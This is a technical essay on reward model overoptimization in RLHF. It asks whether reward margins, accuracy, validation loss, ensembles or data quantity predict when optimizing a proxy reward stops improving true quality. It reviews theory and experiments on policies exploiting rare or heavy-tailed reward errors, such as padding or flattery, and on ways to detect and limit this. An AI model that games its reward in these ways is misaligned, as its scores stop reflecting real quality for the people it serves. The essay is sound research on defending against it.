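Best-of-n has much lower limits at the same KL divergence because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was before. A trained policy has no such cap, so all of its divergence could come from producing one kind of overrated answer more often. The percentages are upper limits, and a real policy may stay far below them if good responses score as highly as overrated ones.

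Margin theory still helps under light optimization. If errors are rare under the initial policy, they are still fairly rare in the best of 4 or the best of 10. Sriraman and Block prove a similar result for pairs. They define the error as the share of pairs, with both responses drawn from the initial policy, that the reward model and the true reward rank differently. A ranking margin bound limits this error if the training pairs come from the initial policy and the labels are correct. If one of the two responses is instead the winner of a best-of-n selection, the error is at most n times as large. A reward model that misranks 1% of ordinary pairs could therefore misrank up to 10% after best-of-10, and at best-of-100 the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. With an error of 20%, the bound reaches 100% at n = 5, although part of a measured 20% error may come from inconsistent labels.

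Sriraman and Block also show that drawing more samples need not do more damage. Their method draws many samples and picks one at random from the top 1/M by score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With M = 100, no response becomes more than about 100 times as likely as it was before selection, even if the developer draws a million samples.

To use any of these limits, we need to know that ε is small, which is hard to establish. If ε were 0.001, about ten of the 10,000 responses in a test set of 5,000 pairs would be overrated. Even if all ten were rejected responses, and overrating them lowered each pair's margin by 5 units, the average margin would fall by only 0.01.

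### What a worst-case guarantee would need

Optimization would do little harm if the reward model's score were within some small e of the gold reward for every possible response. The reward margin between two responses equals the gold margin plus the difference between their two errors, which cannot exceed 2e. The reward model would therefore correctly order any pair with a reward margin above 2e. With e = 0.5, a margin of 1.2 guarantees the correct order, but a margin of 0.8 does not. For any n, best-of-n would also pick a response whose gold reward is within 2e of the best in the sample.

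Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use a similar argument in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* to show that a pair keeps its order whenever the error in its margin is smaller than its true margin. In both versions, wide margins protect against errors of a known size. Margin bounds do not provide that size. They limit the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, but place no limit on the error for any one response.

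A smoothness assumption can extend a guarantee from checked responses to nearby unchecked ones. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. Suppose the reward model's error is at most 0.2 on responses that people have checked, and the error is Lipschitz in the embedding with L = 0.5. At a distance d from the nearest checked response, the error is then at most 0.2 + 0.5d. A margin of 1 guarantees that two responses are ranked correctly if both are within 0.6 of a checked response, and a margin of 3 extends that distance to 2.6. This is the best theoretical case for the hypothesis, since the guarantee from a larger margin covers more of the responses that a policy might move toward.

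L could be enormous because it has to allow for sudden changes in both the reward model and the gold reward. In the earlier example of a 20-layer network, the limit on the overall stretch was more than 3,300. With L that high, a margin of 3 certifies a distance of only 0.0004. The gold reward may be no smoother, since one wrong sign can ruin a mathematical proof while barely changing its embedding. A developer who widens the margins by scaling up the scores also raises the reward model's contribution to L.

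Ordinary training also does nothing to keep the policy inside the certified region. KL divergence measures changes in probability, so it can stay modest even when the policy moves to responses with very different embeddings, if the initial policy sometimes produced those responses. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

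They describe the resulting failures in terms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unfamiliar cases where the usual link between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main reason gold reward fell in their experiments.

### How much damage a small average error allows

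A low average error can hide a large error on a few responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how much this can hurt best-of-n. They assume a known mean squared error between the learned and true rewards, averaged over the initial policy's responses. They prove that, in the worst case, best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy by an amount that grows like √n times the root-mean-square error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

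A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. All of that error could come from 1% of responses that the reward model overrates by 0.5, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of these overrated responses, and it will then pick one if they score highest.

Better algorithms can reduce the problem but not remove it. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst case for any method that relies on the initial policy's samples and their scores depends on how well the initial policy covers the responses of the target policy, the one the method is trying to match. If the target policy makes its responses 100 times as likely as the initial policy does, on average, an error of 0.05 can cause an unavoidable shortfall in reward of at least 0.125. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward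 Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) makes the general point that a reward model can have a small error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less reward than a better policy would have.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the average. A related measure, chi-squared divergence, averages the ratio itself, so the same response counts as about 1,000. Huang and colleagues show that a chi-squared penalty can achieve the best possible guarantee, up to a constant, while a KL penalty can fail to do so at every setting of β.

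Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favorably than Huang and colleagues (a group that included Block) because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues measure average reward, so one disastrous response can cancel out many small improvements. Sriraman and Block measure win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats a fresh one from the initial policy, so a disastrous response counts the same as a slightly disappointing one. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly as good as any method can be, and the chi-squared method can do much worse. Win rate is closer to how developers usually train and test reward models, but I would put more weight on average reward wherever a few very bad responses matter. Both papers show that best-of-n can get worse if n is too large.

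### Accurate margins on the wrong pairs

A stronger result would show that the margins are accurate as well as the rankings. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves such a result for a common way of building datasets, in which a judge picks the best of N responses and the dataset pairs it with either the worst response or a random one of the others. The paper compares two reward functions by taking the difference between the margins they give each pair, squaring it, and averaging over all pairs. It calls this the margin semi-norm.

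For pairs of the best response and a random one, the learned reward function provably approaches a reference function that ranks all responses correctly. The gap between the two functions shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1). For pairs of the best and worst responses, it shrinks exponentially. Both results assume unlimited data and a bounded class of reward functions.

Unlike an ordinary distance, a semi-norm can be zero between two different functions. If two reward functions assign the same margin to every pair in the dataset, the gap between them is zero, even if they give completely different rewards to responses that the dataset never compares. A policy may well start producing those responses as it is optimized. The paper leaves open how this affects policy optimization.

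It also describes a case in which margins grow as coverage shrinks. The reference function's margins increase roughly in proportion to N. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles of quality, each extra candidate adds about log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the margin, so going from N = 4 to N = 16 adds about 7 units. Meanwhile, the comparisons increasingly involve a few top responses, and the dataset contains less evidence about the rest. Someone looking only at the margins would conclude that the reward model was becoming much more reliable.

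The same three researchers measure coverage with a quantity called connectivity. For each pair of reward functions in the class, they divide the average squared difference in margins on the training comparisons by the same average on the target comparisons. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. If it is 0.01, an average squared margin error of 0.01 on the training comparisons could be as large as 1 on the target comparisons. During optimization, the target is the policy's current output, so connectivity can change at every step.

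*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tests the idea on real preference data. It trains simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using fixed embeddings from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It then tests all the reward models on general instruction-following comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average raw margin | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
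|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The SHP reward model had the smallest margins but beat both models trained largely on safety comparisons. UltraFeedback's reward model had the largest margins and the highest accuracy, despite lower connectivity than SHP's, so the margins had some predictive value. With only four datasets, this evidence is suggestive at best. The test data also stayed fixed, whereas a policy under optimization would keep moving toward the reward model's mistakes.

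### Noise that the raw margin misses

A reward model whose scores contain random errors can also overstate progress on ordinary responses, because picking the highest score partly means picking a large positive error. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and its simplest case is the earlier example of a proxy with independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, the formula from Gao and colleagues gives the real share of the proxy gain as the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances.

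Two reward models can have the same average margin even when different shares of their proxy gains are real. For example, if the gold variance is 1 and the models' noise variances are 0.25 and 1, then 80% of any proxy gain is real in the first model and 50% in the second. If both models score a large set of pairs in which the label always names the response with the higher gold reward, the average raw margin is 1.13 for both. The noise is as likely to raise a pair's margin as to lower it, so it cancels out of the average.

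The normalized margin, which divides the margin by the standard deviation of the proxy scores, does distinguish the two models, at 1.01 for the quieter one and 0.80 for the noisier one. But in this setting it adds nothing to an ordinary accuracy test, which separates them just as well, at 85% and 75%. Accuracy, the normalized margin and the real share of the gain all depend here only on the correlation between proxy and gold rewards, so any one of them determines the other two.

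*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) derives the same link between accuracy and the real share, but some of the reward models trained for the paper did not follow it.

Raw margins do reflect noise once the scores are calibrated. If a developer shrinks each model's scores until they are the best available estimates of the gold reward, the average margins become 0.90 and 0.56. The shrunken proxy also stops overstating the gold reward in this example, but best-of-n picks exactly the same responses, so the policy is no better than before. A narrower gap between proxy and gold gains can therefore come from a change of scale alone.

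Gold reward never falls with this kind of noise, so a decline requires errors that are distributed differently. A third hypothetical reward model shows how small the difference can be. It scores 99.9% of responses exactly right and adds 10 points to the other 0.1%, chosen at random regardless of quality.

| | Noise variance 0.25 | Noise variance 1 | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw margin | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
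| Normalized margin | 1.01 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Gold gain, best of 10 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| Gold gain, best of 100 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| Gold gain, best of 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 1.37 |

The model with rare errors has the highest accuracy and the highest normalized margin. It also gives the best results up to n = 100. At n = 1,000 it is the worst of the three, and its gold gain has fallen by 40% from its level at n = 100. No average over ordinary pairs would have warned of this, because a thousandth of the responses cause all of the damage. (At much larger n the gold reward slowly recovers, since nearly every sample then contains several overrated responses and best-of-n picks the best of those.)

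### When errors have heavy tails

That recovery depends on every overrated response gaining the same 10 points. If some errors are far larger than others, best-of-n picks the response with the largest error instead of the best of the overrated responses. Whether this happens depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Incomes and insurance losses are often modeled as heavy-tailed, with a few extreme cases making up much of the total.

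If the errors have light tails, KL divergence limits how much a policy can exploit them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the average reward can rise by at most a multiple of √KL if the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The same reasoning applies to the average error, so errors cannot add much to the average reward of a policy that stays close to its starting point.

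Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors remove this protection. Some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, while the gold reward barely changes. These policies produce responses with extreme errors slightly more often. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, and a policy produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, up from one in a billion. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 100,000 in one response out of 10,000 gives the same gain with about 0.002 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an average gain of 10 would require 50 nats.

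The earlier limit on how often a policy can produce overrated responses still holds here, and 1% is well below it. But it doesn't limit the size of the errors, which can grow without bound when the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than the gold reward, then as the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the remaining responses eventually returns to its ordinary level and does not recover.

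These results describe what could happen. Kwa and colleagues note that policies with low KL divergence and enormous proxy reward are only one kind of high-scoring policy, and that training might not find them. A reward model that takes text of limited length as input also has a maximum score, so the tail of its score distribution can resemble a heavy one only over some range.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores on random strings and on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The best string they found in an adversarial search for high-scoring text scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence.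 Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

If real reward models have light tails, something else must explain why gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors let gold reward rise without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided the errors are independent of quality. This result describes only the limit, so gold reward could still dip temporarily, as it does in the table. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. Features that inflate a score, such as padding or flattery, may also make a response worse, so a policy that exploits these errors may also lower quality.

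Errors do not even have to favor bad responses on average. In one of their examples, gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if they are more than 1 away from the average, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet a strict enough threshold selects almost entirely mediocre responses with lucky errors. Their gold reward ends up no higher than 1, while the threshold can rise forever. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected responses bunch at the upper edge of the noisy range, which makes it 1.)

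## What have experiments found to predict overoptimization?

In theory, gold reward falls because of a few overrated responses that barely affect averages over ordinary pairs. To find out what matters in practice, researchers first measure a property of each reward model, then optimize a policy against that model and check whether the property predicted the result. They have tested size, training data, validation loss and accuracy, but have studied margins much less.

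### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments. Their gold model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept a tenth of them for validation. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose.

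A formula with two coefficients fitted each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Each reward model has its own α and β. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

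The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This occurs at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold gain is α²/(4β). For a hypothetical reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. For a second model with the same α but β = 0.15, the peak is 1.67, at 11.1 nats and about 180,000 samples. At n = 10, the two models' gold gains differ by only 8%. A modest change in β can therefore change the number of samples needed to reach the peak by a factor of more than 100, and an experiment that stopped at n = 1,000 would end before gold reward fell with either model.

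These formulas do not cover every case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes later theoretical work that allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline then improvement. With positive coefficients, the best-of-n formula produces only the rise then fall.

Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization. Under best-of-n, both fitted coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β shrank as the proxies grew. Since log d is zero at d = 1, these curves all pass through the same gold reward at 1 nat and separate afterwards. By that fit, the gold reward a policy had gained after 1 nat did not predict how well the reward model would resist overoptimization later.

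Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is encouraging for the hypothesis because it suggests resistance depends mostly on the reward model, at least when the policy and reward model come from the same family.

Adding a KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores but did not change the gold reward that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. The gap and the peak gold reward are therefore partly separate outcomes, and a statistic that predicts one may not predict the other.

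### Validation loss

More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one did not change the gold score, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's size and amount of training data both affect its robustness through its validation loss, the average loss on held-out pairs. If so, two reward models with equal validation loss should be equally robust, even if they differ in size and data. The team plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the idea.

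Validation loss is a margin statistic, since the loss on each pair depends only on its raw margin. Wider margins lower the loss on correctly ranked pairs and raise it on wrongly ranked ones. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly with a margin of 1 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −1. Its average margin is 0.6 and its loss is 0.51. Tripling every score raises the average margin to 1.8, but also raises the loss to 0.65. Evidence that low validation loss predicts resistance would therefore support a version of the hypothesis in which wide margins on wrongly ranked pairs count against a model, but not the version in which a wider average margin is always better.

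In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample: of five reward models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. They rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The five reward models had 44 million parameters each and were trained on identical data. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

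The two results are compatible because they cover different ranges of loss. The earlier comparison spans reward models of very different sizes trained on very different amounts of data, so their losses vary widely. The five reward models of Coste and colleagues had nearly the same loss, and with only five models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Their result therefore cannot show that validation loss is useless. But a developer choosing among several similar reward models faces a choice much like the one in their experiment, where validation loss was misleading about which model was safe.

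The random seed alone could also determine whether gold reward fell. All five reward models were trained on the same comparisons and fitted them about equally well. They must have differed on responses that the held-out pairs hardly covered.

### Disagreement between reward models

If the random seed affects which responses a reward model overrates, comparing several reward models trained with different seeds should reveal some of the errors. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

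For example, suppose four reward models give a response a score of 2 and a fifth gives it 7, while all five give a second response 2.5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so averaging favors the first response. Taking the lowest score for each response favors the second, by 2.5 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from each average also favors the second, by 2.5 to 1. The fifth reward model alone would favor the first response by a margin of 4.5, and that margin would not show that the other four models score the first response lower than the second.

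The researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and repeated the experiment with a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human judges. Best-of-n showed no overoptimization when it used the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty, but averaging the scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average result for a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

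Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The two cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when the team added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

When PPO optimized the average score with noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. So without the penalty, the policy was moving toward responses on which the reward models disagreed, as we would expect if it was exploiting the errors of individual models.

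Disagreement among the five reward models cannot reveal a mistake they all share, and models trained on the same data from the same starting network probably share many. Still, it adds information that one model's margins lack, because a wide margin looks the same whether it comes from a real difference in quality or from an error.

### Accuracy

Developers most often judge a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs. Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations.

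To measure success they used what they call the normalized drop ratio:

(gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold reward itself).

Both runs start from the same initial policy and use the same settings. If optimizing the gold reward directly raises it by 2 points and optimizing the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means both runs raised the gold reward equally, and a negative ratio means the policy optimized on the proxy ended up worse than it started. The ratio describes only the end of a run, so 0.6 could come from a gold reward that rose slowly throughout or from one whose gain peaked at 1.8 points and fell back to 1.2.

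The team measured reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the ratio. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Here it was 0.753 for best-of-n with 1,280 samples and 0.610 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

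Accuracy alone cannot predict overoptimization. The accuracy of model A, judged by model B, is the share of pairs on which they agree, so it stays the same if A and B swap roles, whereas the normalized drop ratio could change. In one set of best-of-n runs, where the model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, gold reward hardly fell. With a model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar levels of accuracy.

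Accuracy was also less useful within a narrower range of reward models. In a further test, the correlation was much lower among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data, possibly because varying the amount of data produced such similar models. Validation loss had the same problem across seeds.

The choice of test pairs also mattered. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted outcomes best when the better response came from the middle of the quality range and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most useful pairs contrasted a response near the top with one from the middle. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to judge more of the best responses. A margin statistic would probably depend on the test pairs too, and a wide average margin between good answers and terrible ones may be a poor predictor of PPO outcomes.

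Errors confined to the best responses can be harmful even when they barely affect a reward model's accuracy. If a model ordered the top 5% of responses at random and everything else correctly, it could misrank a pair only when both responses came from that 5%, which happens in one random pair out of 400. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers disagreement limited to the top 5% and finds that a more cautious selection rule could get about 10% more reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly objects that comparing average rewards misses differences among high-scoring responses, so it standardizes the proxy and gold scores and compares their full distributions.

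### Designing a better test

If accuracy depends on which pairs go into the test, choosing better pairs might make it a better predictor of overoptimization. Kim, Kang and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, 2025) tried 16 test designs. They used mathematics problems, where correct answers can stand in for the gold reward, and 14 publicly available reward models instead of proxies trained for the experiment.

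Their measure of overoptimization, γ, compares the best-of-n curves of proxy and gold reward, up to 1,024 samples. They fit the formula of Gao and colleagues to each curve, then divide the area between the fitted curves by the area under the gold curve. γ is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the gold gain is always half the proxy gain. It therefore measures how much a reward model overstates progress, not whether gold reward falls. Its value also depends on how researchers put the two rewards on a common scale.

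γ was a good predictor of how well the optimized policies solved problems, with an r² above 0.7 even for PPO. (r² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another.) But measuring γ took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that took less computation and whose scores would correlate with γ.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Score | r² with γ, mathematics policy | r² with γ, general policy |
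|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair ranked correctly | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, written by a person | One, from a random model | Pair ranked correctly | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Pair ranked correctly | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.41 | 0.32 |
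| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

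The first row is the design that RewardBench uses for mathematics, and its scores were almost unrelated to overoptimization. The human-written solutions were short, averaging 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those from the version of GPT-4 without RLHF tended to be wordy. A reward model could therefore rank many of these pairs correctly just by favoring short answers. Rewriting the human solutions in a step-by-step style raised their average length to 407 tokens and made the test far more informative about overoptimization.

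The same problem would affect margins. On the RewardBench pairs, a wide margin might reflect length or style as much as correctness, so comparing average margins could favor reward models that rely on the shortcut a policy will later exploit.

The strictest scores also tracked γ best. A reward model passes the test with nine incorrect responses only if the smallest of its nine margins is positive, so a single overrated incorrect response makes it fail. This fits the theory that a few badly overrated responses cause the damage. However, the score uses only the sign of the smallest margin, and the experiment didn't test whether the margin's size would have predicted γ better.

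Benchmark designs that tracked γ more closely did not always predict PPO results better. One design had an r² near 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO. Kim and colleagues interpret this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks and advise against designing a test just to match γ. Their interpretation may be right, but with 14 reward models, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Choosing the best of 16 designs using the same reward models also makes the chosen design look better than it would on new ones.

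Tests with real users raise similar doubts about older benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained language models with different reward models, then collected votes on the results from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that users liked less. The paper's best-of-n tests also showed that overoptimization can start early, as many reward models began to choose worse answers to a set of programming problems within 32 samples, or 2.5 nats.

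*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old benchmark with harder questions, mostly new ones from real users. Its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results and are a helpful signal for PPO, but PPO results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. The earlier experiments, which found that policy size hardly mattered, used GPT-3 models for both, so this effect could not have appeared in them. No property of a reward model alone, including its margins, can fully predict how well it will work with every policy.

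### The number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues approach the question from the other direction and ask how much gold reward a set of comparisons can support at all. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K)).

The K part is the familiar square-root limit, which is σ√(2K) when gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

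The dependence on M comes from the number of responses the data covers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In the paper's model, each response has its own independent reward, so the labels provide no information about responses outside the dataset. Only a fraction p of responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, so the data covers at most about 2pM candidates for that prompt. Even someone who knew all their rewards could only pick the best one, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

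If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, the two limits are equal at K = log 601, or 6.4 nats, which is roughly the KL from taking the best of 1,600 samples. Moving the policy beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. The paper therefore recommends letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

This ceiling does not depend on how a developer trains the reward model, so a method that widens the margins without adding comparisons cannot raise it, although it might bring the reward model closer to it. The argument assumes that comparisons carry no information about other responses, but actual reward models generalize to text outside their training data. Only p could account for how well they generalize, and nobody can measure p directly.

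In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached with up to 8,192 samples. A straight line in √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were clean, and 95% to 96% when the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, so that a third of them differed from the clean ones.

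Those fits test only part of the law because each uses only the peak over n. They check how gold reward depends on M, but not how M and K limit it together. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. The team also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

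Even so, data quantity is one of the better-supported predictors of how high gold reward can go. Returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%, and doubling M from there adds less than 3%.

### Have researchers tested margins directly?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether margins across a set of reward models correlate with the peak of the gold reward or with the gap between proxy and gold gains. *RePO* (2025) plots performance against the average margin, but it follows models through direct training on preferences instead of comparing reward models. A side result from Wen and colleagues comes closest to such a test.

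Researchers compared several measures of reward model quality, using five responses per prompt. One was expected calibration error, which measures whether reward margins are the right size. To compute it, they grouped pairs of responses by reward margin and compared the share that the reward model ranked correctly with the share implied by the Bradley-Terry model. If the margins in one group are about 2, the reward model should rank 88% of those pairs correctly. If it ranks only 75% correctly, that group has an error of 13 percentage points.

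| Measure of the reward model | Uses the size of score gaps? | Correlation with best-of-n outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all pairs | No | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Rank correlation with gold scores (Spearman) | No | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Linear correlation with gold scores (Pearson) | Yes | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Expected calibration error | Yes | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error barely predicted the outcome. This is not very surprising, because calibration error depends on the scale of the scores, and scale has no effect on best-of-n and probably mattered little in these PPO runs, which had no KL penalty. The result is evidence against using the accuracy of raw margins to predict resistance. It is not a direct test of margin width, because reward models with wide and narrow margins can be equally well calibrated.

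The other rows are more informative about normalized margins. Pearson correlation depends on how far apart the scores are, while Spearman correlation uses only their order, and neither depends on the scale of the scores. If the sizes of the gaps added useful information to the ranking, Pearson correlation should have predicted outcomes better than Spearman. The two predicted outcomes almost equally well under both methods. However, these correlations are averages over five ordinary responses per prompt, so they would miss the rare errors that matter most at large n.

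All ten reward models also had the same architecture, and their training included a small penalty on large scores, so their margins may have varied less than those of reward models that developers would choose between.

Malik and colleagues use a normalized margin in one section of their benchmark. The section has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. Part of the section's score depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread of scores among the correct ones. If "red" scores 5, "green" scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1, the margin between the worst correct answer and the best wrong one is 3, well above the spread of 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result, because the margin and the spread would grow by the same factor.

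Two reward models with similar overall averages, 76.1 and 75.5, scored 88.3 and 67.4 on this part of the benchmark, so the average can hide large differences here. The score for this part also includes ordinary accuracy, so even a strong correlation with optimization results would not show that the margin was responsible.

A direct test would need reward models with similar accuracy but clearly different normalized margins, since otherwise an apparent effect of margins might be due to accuracy. The test would also need more reward models than most studies have used. With 14, a correlation below about 0.53 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Finally, the test would have to measure gold reward as well as proxy reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the reward model with the most widely spread scores produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it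 was inaccurate and brought no benefit in gold reward.

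## Do wide margins on a policy's own outputs mean resistance or faster optimization?

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the gaps between the scores of its own responses, so wide gaps make the proxy reward rise faster. The evidence that wide gaps also make a reward model more resistant to overoptimization is much weaker, and some evidence suggests they make it less resistant.

### Reward variance is a margin statistic

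Researchers usually summarize these gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy reward over a policy's responses to one prompt. Let r and r′ be the scores of two responses sampled independently. Expanding the square gives

average of (r − r′)² = 2 × (average of r²) − 2 × (average of r)² = 2 × (reward variance).

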